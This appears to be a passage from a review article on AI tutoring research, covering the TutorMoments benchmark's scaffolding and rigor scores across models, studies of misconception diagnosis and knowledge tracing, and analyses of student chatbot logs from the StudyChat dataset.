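The tutor model reads the session up to the cut point and then writes the tutor's next three turns. Claude Opus 4.6 writes the student's replies to the first two. Claude has a description of the real student's mood, habits and misconceptions, and it can also read the rest of the original session, which the tutor model can't.

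Ai2 illustrates the procedure with a lesson on fractions. A student asked what 4/4 means could only repeat "four fourths". The human tutor stated the rule that a number over itself equals 1 and went through 2/2, 3/3 and 4/4. The model instead asked the student to imagine a pizza cut into four pieces and say what they would have if they had all four. When the simulated student said one whole, the model asked about 5/5 and then suggested working out 2/5 + 3/5 together. The scoring system classed this as scaffolding, specifically as a different way of representing the problem.

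Even with so much information, the simulated students in early trials learned unrealistically easily. Zhang and colleagues also built a way to score the students' progress, but left it out of the benchmark because they doubted that the simulations were realistic. TutorMoments therefore scores only what the tutor does. This avoids some of the problems with simulated students, but the tutor's second and third turns still depend on the student's replies. If a struggling student suddenly understands everything, a tutor that keeps helping may seem to be over-scaffolding.

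### The three scores

A Claude model does the scoring. It first writes a short description of what the tutor did, in the style of the teachers' descriptions, and then breaks this into single actions. From these it decides whether the tutor scaffolded, pushed for rigor or over-scaffolded. The scores are:

- Appropriate scaffolding = scaffolding moments in which the tutor scaffolded without over-scaffolding / 260
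- Appropriate rigor = rigor moments in which the tutor pushed for rigor without over-scaffolding / 260
- Avoids over-scaffolding = all moments without over-scaffolding / 520

The researchers checked the scorer against the teachers' own descriptions of human tutors. They used F1, which combines the share of the scorer's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect scorer. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.93 for scaffolding but only 0.64 for pushes for rigor. It found 55% of the pushes the teachers had described, and 76% of the pushes it reported matched the teachers' descriptions. It therefore reported only about 73 pushes for every 100 the teachers described, so the rigor scores may be somewhat too low.

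Over-scaffolding was also hard to score. At least one teacher had mentioned it in 72% of the cases the scorer flagged, but two or more had in only 36%. Teachers were not asked to list everything a tutor did, so some of these gaps reflect what they chose to write about. These comparisons used human tutors' sessions, so they do not show how accurate the scorer is on replies written by models.

### Measuring whether a tutor adapts

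A replay can count as a success even if it includes both scaffolding and a push for rigor. That is reasonable over three turns, because a tutor might ask a hard question, see that it was too hard and add a hint. But it also means that a tutor could do well on all three scores by giving every student a small hint and then asking for an explanation, without paying attention to the situation.

To check for this, Zhang and colleagues sorted tutors' actions into kinds, such as hints, explanations and requests for justification. They then used KL divergence, the same quantity that measures a model's drift during preference training, to compare the actions in the two situations:

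D(S‖R) = Σ P_S(a) × ln(P_S(a) / P_R(a))

P_S(a) is the share of a tutor's actions in scaffolding moments that are of kind a, and P_R(a) is the share in rigor moments. A tutor that behaves identically in both gets 0. Suppose a tutor only ever gives hints or asks for justification. If 80% of its actions are hints in scaffolding moments and 50% are in rigor moments, then

D(S‖R) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

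Swapping the two situations gives about 0.22. The measure is not symmetric, so the paper reports both directions.

The divergence is useful only alongside the other scores, because a tutor that gave hints to students who were doing well and harder problems to students who were stuck would also get a high value.

### Results under two prompts

Each model tutored with two prompts. The plain prompt told it to use everything it knew about great tutoring to respond appropriately. The detailed prompt, which the paper calls "evaluation-aware", described the choice between support and rigor and warned against both kinds of mistake. This prompt also called over-scaffolding the most common failure in tutoring and told the model to avoid it.

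In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the plain prompt and the figure after it is for the detailed one. The divergence is the average of the two directions.

| Tutor | Appropriate scaffolding | Appropriate rigor | Avoids over-scaffolding | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% → 85.8% | 20.8% → 83.1% | 46.2% → 89.6% | 0.18 → 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% → 83.1% | 8.5% → 79.2% | 43.7% → 91.3% | 0.14 → 0.33 |
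| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% → 89.6% | 22.3% → 71.2% | 54.6% → 85.4% | 0.14 → 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3% → 88.5% | 15.8% → 64.6% | 59.8% → 81.7% | 0.16 → 0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9% → 77.3% | 4.6% → 53.1% | 17.3% → 66.5% | 0.05 → 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5% → 71.2% | 8.8% → 49.2% | 37.9% → 62.3% | 0.14 → 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.1% → 73.8% | 2.3% → 40.4% | 18.8% → 59.8% | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| Human tutors | 45.8% | 18.2% | 49.6% | 0.18 |

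With the plain prompt, every model over-scaffolded in at least 40% of moments, and GPT-5.5 did so in 83%. GPT-5.5 appropriately pushed for rigor in only 12 of the 260 moments that called for it.

GPT-5.5's low rigor score is mainly a result of over-scaffolding, and it may have asked students to think harder more often than the score suggests. It avoided over-scaffolding in 90 of all 520 moments, and 70 of those were successes in scaffolding moments. This leaves at most 20 rigor moments in which it did not over-scaffold, and it pushed for rigor in 12 of them. In the other 240 or more rigor moments, it gave too much help, so any push would have earned no credit.

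The human tutors made a different mistake. They avoided over-scaffolding in about 258 moments but did what the teachers wanted in only about 166 of them. In the other 92, they didn't give the right kind of help or challenge. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 had just 8 such moments.

The teachers deliberately looked for moments when the human tutor could have done better, so the benchmark contains a disproportionate number of human failures. The models were not tested on their own worst moments in the same way, so the scores don't show that most of them tutor better than people. On its *TutorMoments-Preview* page, Ai2 describes the human scores as a naturalistic reference, not a ceiling.

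The format may also put the human tutors at a disadvantage. The researchers scored them on the same number of turns as the models, but a turn in these spoken sessions averages fewer than ten words. That leaves a person little room to give a hint and then ask for an explanation, which a model can easily do in one written message.

### Capability across developers and within them

When models came from different developers, the more capable one was not always the better tutor. GPT-5.5 is much newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and generally more capable, yet it did worse on every score under both prompts. With the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro pushed for rigor appropriately almost five times as often as GPT-5.5. Both models did far better with the detailed prompt, but Gemini still led 71.2% to 53.1%.

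Among models from the same developer, the stronger one usually did better. On both appropriate scaffolding and appropriate rigor, Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 mini under both prompts. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark can detect known differences in size and capability.

The evidence that model size matters is weaker than it looks, though. In both pairs the larger model is also newer, and the researchers let Opus use more reasoning effort than Sonnet. Some of the differences are also small. With the detailed prompt, Opus scored 83.1% on rigor and Sonnet scored 79.2%, a difference of ten moments out of 260, which could easily be chance. The 13-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini is harder to attribute to chance.

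The larger models did not do better on every measure. Sonnet over-scaffolded slightly less often than Opus with the detailed prompt, and GPT-5.4 mini slightly less often than GPT-5.5 with the plain one. With both prompts, GPT-5.4 mini also varied its behaviour more between the two situations than GPT-5.5 did. Google's two models are hard to compare because Gemini 2.5 Pro is an older model from its more powerful line and Gemini 3.5 Flash is a newer one from its faster line.

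A Claude model scored the Claude tutors, which is a concern because models may score their own writing higher. The paper's main text lists the scorer as Claude Opus 4.8, which was also one of the tutors, but its list of settings gives Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat both Claude models on all three scores with the plain prompt, which is some reassurance. But the Claude models had the two highest rigor scores with the detailed prompt, and bias could have contributed to that.

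The researchers also tried models from OpenAI and Google as scorers on the human tutors' sessions. These models agreed with the teachers less closely than Claude did, especially about over-scaffolding, perhaps because the team had developed the scoring instructions using Claude. Rescoring the models' replays with another company's model, using instructions tuned for it, would show whether the ranking depends on the scorer.

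### Better judgment or a new habit

The detailed prompt raised every model's score on all three measures. Appropriate rigor rose by 62 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 71 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So these models already had most of the skill they needed to push for rigor but did not use it under the plain prompt. This is consistent with the idea that much of the over-scaffolding comes from training for helpfulness rather than a lack of ability.

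However, the detailed prompt comes close to giving the models the marking scheme. It tells them not to do the student's thinking, give away the answer or help before the student has shown a need, and the scorer's instructions list nearly the same faults. A large improvement on those faults is encouraging, but less impressive than an improvement on something the prompt didn't mention.

The divergences help distinguish better judgment from a change of habit. Sonnet's rose from 0.14 to 0.33, so it began to distinguish much more between the two situations. Opus's stayed at 0.18, even though its rigor score quadrupled. Opus may have started pushing for rigor more in both kinds of moment, which would not hurt its scores as long as it also scaffolded when necessary. A developer who looked only at the three scores would consider Opus slightly better than Sonnet, but Sonnet may have been adapting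 more closely to the situation.

These divergences are rough. According to Ai2, the paper's calculation used only about 50 moments of each kind and a smoothing method that adds one to every count, which pulls the values towards zero. The difference between 0.14 and 0.16 probably means nothing, but the change in Sonnet's behaviour is large enough to take more seriously.

### The moves that models overuse

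With the plain prompt, models relied heavily on explanations and guiding questions. Guiding questions made up 16% to 23% of each model's actions, compared with 10% for the human tutors. Explanations, which included working through the problem with the student, made up 13% to 34%, compared with 18% for the human tutors, so some models explained less than the tutors did.

With the detailed prompt, explanations fell to 3–15% of actions, and models began asking students to justify their answers 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as the human tutors did. In rigor moments, these requests accounted for almost all of the change in the models' behavior. In scaffolding moments, the models varied their help more, using guiding questions, smaller steps and different representations.

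Human tutors pushed for rigor in more ways than the models did. Ai2 notes that they were much more likely to step back and let the student work alone. This may be harder for a chatbot because it normally replies to every message, but it could still tell a student to try the next two problems and come back with the answers.

Asking for justification is often a good choice, because a student who correctly says that 4.7 is larger than 4.08 may not understand why. But a student who has already explained the idea twice may gain more from a harder problem. The scores don't distinguish between these moves, so a model can score very well by asking for an explanation every time.

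TutorMoments often rewards the kind of request for justification that Pal and colleagues counted as unnecessary when they tested DICE. A trial would have to settle which approach is better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether real students learn more from tutors with higher scores.

### Speed and newer models

The best tutors in the paper were also slow. With the detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than ten seconds on average to complete a reply, whereas a person on a video call typically responds within a second. That delay might not matter much in a typed chat, but it would be awkward in a spoken lesson.

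Ai2 has added newer models to its leaderboard since the paper came out, and reports that some of them combine high scores with quick replies. The leaderboard ranks models by the average of their scores for appropriate scaffolding and appropriate rigor with the detailed prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 led the original seven with 84%, and GPT-5.5 came fifth with 65%. With the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ranked first, with 48%. The plain-prompt ranking may be more relevant to a student who opens a chatbot and just asks it to be a tutor.

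## Tests of whether models diagnose misconceptions

When a student writes that 7² is 14, a tutor has to notice the error, work out the misconception behind it and choose a next question that addresses it. A model might mark 14 as wrong without realising that the student doubled 7, or it might realise this and still give a generic hint. Most benchmarks grade only the tutor's reply, so it's unclear from a low score which step failed.

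### Noticing an error

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found mistakes in about 7% of a language model's feedback on statistics exam answers. Most of the mistakes were in comments on wrong answers, where students needed the feedback. About 11% of those comments were faulty, compared with under 3% of the comments on right answers.

Small models can do much worse. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on three collections of tutoring conversations. Each model had to label a student's latest response correct, incorrect or ambiguous, with or without the conversation before it. The models scored better when they saw more of the conversation in two of the collections, where every response was wrong. In the third, MathDial, three quarters of the responses were right, and all five models scored worse with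 the full conversation.

The extra context mostly made the models more likely to call a response wrong. On average, they called 56% of the MathDial responses wrong without it and 80% wrong with it, when only 25% were. None of the models reached the 75% accuracy that a program would get by calling every response correct. A test made up only of wrong answers would not have shown that the models were calling correct answers wrong.

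A tutor that notices an error must also let the student know. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning minds or generic tutors?*, built the GuideEval benchmark from real conversations about middle-school science. They gave the same conversation contrasting endings, such as the student answering correctly or incorrectly, or being confused or understanding. Fifteen models wrote the tutor's next message for 5,177 of these endings, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. A message earned 1 point for stating clearly whether the answer was right, 0.5 for implying it and 0 for misjudging it.

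Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.95 after right answers and 0.48 after wrong ones, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.87 and 0.43. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a preference for politeness over correction. These scores don't mean that the models missed half the errors, because a tutor who replies "what is 7 × 7?" implies the error without announcing it, and would get half marks for what may be a good question. SocraticLM's average of 0.14 is harder to explain this way, since at least 72% of its messages after wrong answers must have scored zero.

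Errors in reasoning are hardest to notice when the answer is correct, as when a student picks 4.7 over 4.08 as the larger number for a bad reason. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) reports 84% accuracy on 61 test cases with a prompt that gave explicit guidance about such cases, and 59% with a prompt from earlier research. Models may miss many of these errors because their prompts don't tell them to check for them.

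### Naming the misconception

Lee and colleagues also asked their five models to pick the misconception behind each of 220 wrong answers from a list of 55 maths misconceptions. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The table gives each model's best result from five methods, alongside its score for noticing errors in single MathDial responses. The last column shows how often a simulated student succeeded on a new problem after the model tutored it, as judged by GPT-5-mini.

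| Model | Noticing errors (F1) | Naming the misconception | Student succeeded after tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.44 | 55% | 84.4% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.35 | 48% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 | 38% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 33% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 25% | 77.8% |

Mistral was the best of the five models at noticing errors and the worst at naming them, so a test of one ability is a poor substitute for a test of the other. The models rank in the same order for naming misconceptions and tutoring. This could be because diagnosis helps tutoring, or just because generally better models do better at both.

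Real tutors have to consider far more than 55 possible misconceptions. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) collected 922 conversations from an online maths platform. The platform's human tutors had used 546 different labels for the students' misconceptions. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the whole list and had it pick the ten most likely labels, it put the right one first less often than simple keyword matching did.

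Their own method has three steps: generate, retrieve and rerank. First, a language model reads the question, the student's answer and the conversation, and writes a short guess at the misconception. Next, a much smaller model converts the guess and every label on the list into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. A program keeps the labels whose embeddings point in the most similar direction to the guess, as measured by

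cos(G, T) = G · T / (|G| × |T|)

where G is the embedding of the guess and T that of a label. Finally, a language model reads this shortlist and puts it in order. It can concentrate on a few candidates, and it can recognise two descriptions of the same error even when they share few words.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, reranking moved the correct label up to first place in 73 of 229 cases. The much smaller Qwen2.5 7B did about as well overall, putting the correct label in the top three more often than Claude but in the top ten less often. The best system was Qwen2.5 7B after further training on tutors' labels. Part of that improvement was stylistic, because the trained model wrote short descriptions like the tutors' own, which are easier to match.

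Similar wording can also mislead the system. In one case it reported that a student had mistaken a line's horizontal change for its gradient, but the tutor had labelled the error as mistaking the y-intercept for the gradient. Students with these two misconceptions need different help. The task was also easier than ordinary tutoring in one way, because Mitton and colleagues kept only conversations in which a tutor had rated the misconception at least 75% likely.

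Lee and colleagues tried the same three steps on their shorter list. Mistral's accuracy rose from 8% to 25%, and three other models improved slightly, but Qwen3.5 fell from 55% to 52%. The method seems most useful when the list is long or the model is weak.

No method can diagnose much from a student who types very little. In a trial of Khanmigo, most student messages were one or two words long, according to *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026). Diagnosing a whole class is easier, because a wrong answer chosen by hundreds of students is much better evidence than one student's one-word reply. In *What Don't You Understand?*, Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026) gave a language model quiz questions, lecture transcripts and the answers that medical students had chosen, and experts rated its descriptions of the misconceptions as excellent.

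### Tracking what a student knows

Some tutoring software doesn't try to name misconceptions. It estimates the chance that a student has mastered each skill and updates this after every answer, which is called knowledge tracing. Suppose the software starts by giving a student a 40% chance of knowing how to square numbers. It assumes that a student who knows the skill slips 10% of the time, and that one who doesn't still answers correctly 20% of the time. After a right answer, Bayes' rule gives

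P(knows | right) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

The classic version also allows for learning during practice. If each attempt has a 10% chance of teaching the skill to a student who lacks it, the estimate becomes 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775. After a wrong answer, the estimate would have fallen to about 0.08, then risen to 0.17 with the same allowance for learning.

Deep knowledge tracing replaces these hand-picked assumptions with a small neural network trained on many students' answer histories. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared such a network with Llama 3 8B, using records from ASSISTments, an online maths platform. The models predicted whether each student would get the next question right. The test set had 724 students and about 43,000 answers.

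The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers also counted how often a model's estimate moved the wrong way, for instance by rising after a wrong answer.

| Model | AUC | Wrong answers it predicted | Updates in the wrong direction | Training time |
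|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.83 | 64% | 41% | 51 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the histories | 0.77 | 64% | 45% | 198 hours |
| Llama 3 8B, without that training | 0.69 | 20% | 50% | none |

Without special training, Llama predicted that students would correctly answer four out of five questions that they went on to get wrong. GPT-4.1 had similarly overestimated chemistry students. Llama's updates also went in the wrong direction about half the time. The specialised network was clearly better, although its 41% was not impressive either.

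This is good evidence against using a small language model for this job, but weaker evidence about language models in general. The researchers tested only one model, and its prompt gave the number and skill of each past question but not the text. Hooshyar and colleagues mention earlier research in which GPT-4 and another large model, given richer descriptions, predicted the next answer as well as deep knowledge tracing did.

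A newer benchmark, LongTutor, uses longer histories. *RegulaTutor* (2026) describes 1,000 cases, each with 199 past records, from which the model must classify the student's current state of knowledge into one of four classes. *OmniEdu* reports that its own 27-billion-parameter model, trained for education, came first with 54%, and its 9-billion-parameter version came second with 53.6%. Claude Opus 5 was better than the larger OmniEdu model at finding relevant evidence in the records, but it did not get the best score for diagnosis or for teaching.

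Tutors also can't use knowledge tracing to find out why a student went wrong. A student who uses a wrong rule but gets right answers will look more competent after each answer.

### Whether the teaching changes

A diagnosis is useful only if the tutor acts on it. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies. In 20 of them, the tutor explicitly estimated the student's knowledge or state of mind, and in 14 of those the estimate affected what the tutor did next. Only nine studies combined this with an explicit teaching policy and a measured outcome for the learner or the task.

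Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested whether models use information about a student by removing it from their prompts. They started with 75 short episodes in which children solved equations in a tutoring program while a parent helped. The full prompt for each episode contained the problem, the child's correct and incorrect steps, the program's hints and suggested next step, the skills involved and the chat with the parent. They then made five more versions of each prompt, each missing one of these items, and had three models suggest what the parent should say, which produced 1,350 responses.

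The researchers converted the responses to embeddings and tested whether removing an item changed them by more than chance. Only one of the 15 combinations of model and item gave a significant result: Llama 3 70B's advice changed when the child's incorrect steps were missing. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o showed no reliable change. With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would more likely than not produce at least one significant result, so this one is weak evidence.

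The negative results are also weak evidence. The test compared the change within each episode with the difference between randomly paired responses, most of which came from different episodes, so a model could have altered its advice noticeably and still failed. Every prompt also included the chat with the parent, which sometimes described the error. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that these models adapt well, but it does not show that they ignored the child's mistakes.

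GuideEval gives clearer evidence, although it tests only whether a tutor reacts to an error, not to a particular misconception. Tutors got credit for reworking their explanation after a student answered wrongly or expressed confusion, for example by using an analogy or smaller steps. All 15 models did this more often after confusion than after a wrong answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 85% and 46%. Students with a misconception often aren't confused, so a tutor that changes its explanation only when students say they are confused will miss many of those who most need a different one.

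GPT-4.1's questions also differed little between right and wrong answers. On a scale from 0 (no question) to 3 (a question that requires deeper reasoning), it averaged 2.25 after right answers and 2.13 after wrong ones.

### What counts as a repaired misconception

Lee and colleagues tried to follow the whole process from diagnosing a misconception to correcting it. GPT-5-mini played a student with an assigned misconception, talked to a tutor model for about five turns and then attempted a new problem. The main experiment included 2,250 of the study's more than 5,000 conversations.

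The success rate depended mainly on how the researchers marked the new problem. When the answer had to match the expected text exactly, students succeeded 42.1% of the time. Accepting the right number in any form raised this to 45.8%. When GPT-5-mini judged whether the student had understood, and could overlook an arithmetic slip, the rate rose to 81.3%. On the judge's scores, the best and worst of the five tutors were less than 7 points apart, as were the best and worst of five teaching strategies.

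The judge passed 949 conversations that failed the exact match. In 222 of them, the student had the right number in a different form, so exact matching was plainly too strict. In the other 727, the judge gave credit for an explanation without the expected number. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 97 of 100 clear conversations and 90 of 100 borderline ones, but they too were told to look for understanding and not just the right number. Their agreement shows that the judge applied this standard much as people would, but leaves open whether a student who meets it could solve the next problem.

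The simulated student, GPT-5-mini, is another reason for caution. It solved 98% of the new problems when it had no assigned misconception, but 7% when it had one and received no tutoring. The model was therefore simulating confusion about problems it could usually solve, which may account for some of the tutors' success.

### Giving a tutor the wrong diagnosis

Lee and colleagues ran a test that would be hard to justify with real children. They told some tutors the student's actual misconception, told others a false one of the same general type, and gave others no diagnosis. The students succeeded 76.6% of the time when tutors had the true diagnosis, 80.8% with the false one and 78.5% with none. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

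To check whether the tutors had overlooked the diagnosis in their prompts, the researchers repeated the test with the diagnosis at the top and an instruction to address it directly. The rates were 81.7% with the true diagnosis and 82.1% with the false one. Llama 3.1 8B did 14 points better with the true diagnosis, but the other four models did slightly worse with it than with the false one.

Either the tutors made little use of the diagnosis, or the simulated student overcame its misconception regardless of what they said. The success rates fit both explanations. To tell them apart, someone could read only the tutor's messages and guess which misconception the tutor had been told about. If the guesses were correct, the tutors were using the diagnosis, and the second explanation would be the right one.

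### Do larger models diagnose better?

Larger models seem to be better at naming misconceptions in at least some subjects. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), large reasoning models were best at identifying which of 30 programming misconceptions had produced an answer. In MRBench, Llama 3.1 405B located students' mistakes far more often than the 8-billion-parameter version. But the newer Qwen3.5 9B beat the larger Phi-4 in *MisconceptDialogue*, and Qwen2.5 7B roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 once both used the three-step method.

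It is less clear that larger models then teach differently. In GuideEval, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reworked its explanation after 77% of wrong answers, compared with 67% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But when students were confused, the larger version did so slightly less often (87% against 90%), and it was hardly any better at telling students that they were wrong.

Lee and colleagues also tried two stronger commercial tutors, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The judge passed 88% and 86% of their students, compared with an average of 81% for the five open models, but with exact matching the advantage was only one point. Both models come from their developers' cheaper lines, so the study does not show what the most capable models would do with a good diagnosis.

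### Repetitive practice

Direct evidence on whether chatbots respond to an error by setting more of the same problem is very scarce. The question matters because near-identical problems can hide a wrong rule, as pairs of equally long decimals do. In one case, a student wrote 14 for 7². The human tutor labelled the error as confusing squaring with doubling, while the system built by Mitton and colleagues proposed that the student multiplies the base by the exponent. Both rules give 10 for 5², so setting that problem would not help the tutor choose between them, and both give the right answer for 2².

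The tutor could ask for 5³ instead. A student who multiplies the base by the exponent will say 15, while one who is confused only about squares may correctly say 125. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first, and the chance of a student saying 15 is 90% under the first and 5% under the second. If the student says 15, the probability that they are multiplying the base by the exponent rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. An answer of 10 to 5² would have left it at 50%.

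GuideEval comes closest to measuring repetition. It scores whether a tutor's message moves the lesson forward, and a repetitive or stagnant message gets a zero. After right answers, 5% of Qwen3 32B's messages got a zero, compared with 12% of GPT-4.1's and 36% of SocraticLM's. These figures cover repeated explanations as well as practice problems, but not replies to wrong answers. GuideEval's review of low-scoring replies found tutors repeating explanations that were flawed or that the student had already mastered.

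*MisconceptDialogue* contains one clear case of a tutor nearly copying the original problem. A simulated student had to add up a week of running in which Thursday's run was 20 minutes shorter than usual and Friday's was 10 minutes longer. The tutor, instructed to use a counterexample, changed the 20 minutes to 30 and gave the problem again. The student ignored the change, gave the correct total for the original week and later failed the new problem. Repetition doesn't fully explain the failure, because every tutor failed on this scenario with every strategy, including Socratic questioning.

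A developer can use something other than the language model to choose problems. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month school trial in which students did better on unaided exams when a reinforcement learning system adapted the difficulty of their practice than when they followed a fixed sequence.

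## Records of students using chatbots

Benchmarks test how a chatbot tutors when a researcher asks it to, but many students ask a general chatbot for help with an assignment. Logs of these conversations show how much of the work the chatbot does and how students respond, but they are much weaker evidence of what students learn.

### A year of chats in an AI course

Several teams have analysed the same public record, StudyChat. McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2025), in *The StudyChat Dataset*, built a copy of ChatGPT for an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and collected 2,214 conversations from 203 students in 2024–25. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and its system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant." Students could use it however they liked on seven programming assignments, but not in the three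 exams. They knew that researchers were recording them, which may have changed what they asked.

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) graded the replies by help level, or how much of the task a reply does for the student. The researchers call this "scaffolding level", although a high score means the student has less left to do.

| Help level | What the reply does | Example | Share of replies |
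|---|---|---|---|
| 0, minimal | Gives no useful help with the task | Refuses to complete the assignment | 2.2% |
| 1, prompting | Asks the student to reason or try first | Asks what the student thinks will happen if a setting is too high | 2.0% |
| 2, hinting | Points to a relevant idea or the place of an error | Says which part of the code is probably wrong | 0.3% |
| 3, explaining | Explains an approach that the student must still apply | Explains how a standard method of testing a model works | 40.3% |
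| 4, solving | Gives a complete solution to the student's own task | Writes a working search function using the student's variables | 55.2% |

The table covers 14,637 replies. It leaves out the last reply in each conversation, because the researchers also wanted to see what the student did next.

GPT-4o-mini both wrote and graded the replies. Two of the researchers also graded 300 of them, and the model's grades matched theirs on 76%. The model labeled 57 complete solutions as explanations and 9 explanations as complete solutions. If those error rates hold for all the replies, the true share of complete solutions is about 65%. Prompts to reason may be even rarer than 2%, since the researchers disagreed with all three that the model identified in the sample.

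A high help level can be appropriate, because an explanation is a sensible reply to a question about a concept. About 80% of the chatbot's replies were complete solutions when students asked it to write something, compared with about 40% when they asked about a concept. Some of those conceptual questions were about Python commands, for which a line of working code is the natural answer.

*When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) found far more hints in the same logs. It used a different model to label the style of each reply, and the model detected a "scaffolded hint" in 3,841 of the 5,172 replies to students who seemed to be struggling with a complex task. Lee and colleagues' classifier found 43 hints in all the logs. The larger count probably includes partial guidance inside long explanations. Replies that only hint do seem to be rare. Lee and colleagues found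 just two among the 300 replies they graded by hand, even though they had deliberately included extra replies with low help levels.

### What students did next

The next table shows the four main kinds of message students sent after each level of help. The row for hints covers only 43 replies.

| Help level of the reply | Asked about a concept | Asked the chatbot to write something | Supplied code, an error message or other context | Asked about the assignment or the code |
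|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, minimal | 13.7% | 25.8% | 14.0% | 23.6% |
| 1, prompting | 9.7% | 24.3% | 34.0% | 15.3% |
| 2, hinting | 39.5% | 11.6% | 23.3% | 18.6% |
| 3, explaining | 40.5% | 19.2% | 13.6% | 19.8% |
| 4, solving | 26.0% | 29.7% | 20.6% | 16.3% |

Students asked the chatbot to write something more often after complete solutions, but most of that difference disappears when comparing replies to the same kind of request. Among students who had just asked it to write something, 48.0% did so again after a complete solution and 47.2% after an explanation.

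The evidence for a difference in conceptual questions is stronger. Students who had asked about a concept asked about another 60.7% of the time after an explanation and 53.2% of the time after a complete solution. This gap could still reflect differences between the original questions, since the level of help was not assigned at random.

Abrar and colleagues classified the student's next message as productive if, for example, it continued the task or asked a meaningful follow-up question. Direct answers led to a productive message 62.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for hints. But replies that mainly wrote code did slightly better than hints, at 78.1%. By this definition, a student can continue productively without having done the hard part of the task.

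When confused students were debugging, their problem was still unresolved after 15.0% of direct answers and 8.3% of other replies. The direct answers may have left them stuck, or the chatbot may have given direct answers more often for the hardest bugs.

### Help levels and exam scores

If solutions stop students from learning, the students who received more of them should do worse in exams. Lee and colleagues first predicted each exam score from a student's earlier grades and the kinds of message the student had sent. They then added the average help level to the prediction:

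exam score = constant + b × earlier grades + effects of message counts + d × average help level + error

The number d is the predicted change in score when the average help level rises by one.

| Exam | Variance explained without help level | Variance explained with it | d, in points out of 100 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.3% | 14.3% | +2.0 | 0.07 |
| Second | 30.3% | 31.4% | +2.1 | 0.10 |
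| Third | 24.0% | 25.0% | −1.9 | 0.15 |

Adding help level to the prediction explained only 1 to 2 percentage points more of the variance in students' exam scores, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Students who received more help tended to score slightly higher on the first two exams and slightly lower on the third.

This is a weak test because the students received such similar help. The 203 students received 43 hints in total, so no sizeable group learned mainly from hints. In practice, the study compared students who got more solutions with students who got more explanations, and its classifier often confused solutions with explanations.

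Suppose one student's replies are 50% solutions and 50% explanations, for an average help level of 3.5, while another's are 70% solutions and 30% explanations, for an average of 3.7. Even if each extra level of help lowered exam scores by 5 points, these students' scores would differ by only 1 point, and the standard deviation of the exam scores was about 12 points. Adjusting for the kinds of message students sent also removes some of the variation in help, because the request partly determines the reply. The result is therefore only weak evidence against trials in which unrestricted access to a chatbot harmed learning.

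The link between what students asked and how they scored is also uncertain. McNichols and colleagues conclude that students who asked about concepts and for help with code tended to do better. However, they tested roughly 700 regression coefficients and found only 20 significant, fewer than the 35 or so expected by chance alone.

### What students ask for

Students often use chatbots to get a task done. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) classed 92% of a sample of StudyChat conversations as mainly seeking answers, compared with 66.5% for four university tools designed to guide students. McNichols and colleagues found that questions about concepts were the most common kind of message on StudyChat, at 31%. These findings are compatible, because a student may ask about a concept only to finish the assignment.

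The same student may also ask for different kinds of help on different tasks. In *What the submission does not show* (2026), a study of students' mathematical work, only five of the 15 students who did all three tasks relied on the same kind of request throughout. Across the study, 70% of chat logs contained a request to solve the problem. In the essay-writing experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 49% of the students' messages to ChatGPT asked for explanations.

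A teacher may be able to change these habits. Stone, Zhang and Utter studied a physics class that used GPT-5 (*AI is ready, but are the students?*, 2026). In discussion sessions, 52% of students' requests were for a recipe, such as a list of steps, even though a teaching assistant encouraged them to ask better questions. In a graded assignment at the end of term, the share fell to 22%, and students more often explained their own thinking. The marking guide rewarded this kind of conversation and asked for at least three exchanges, so some students may have written this way to get marks.

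### When students ignore the tutor's questions

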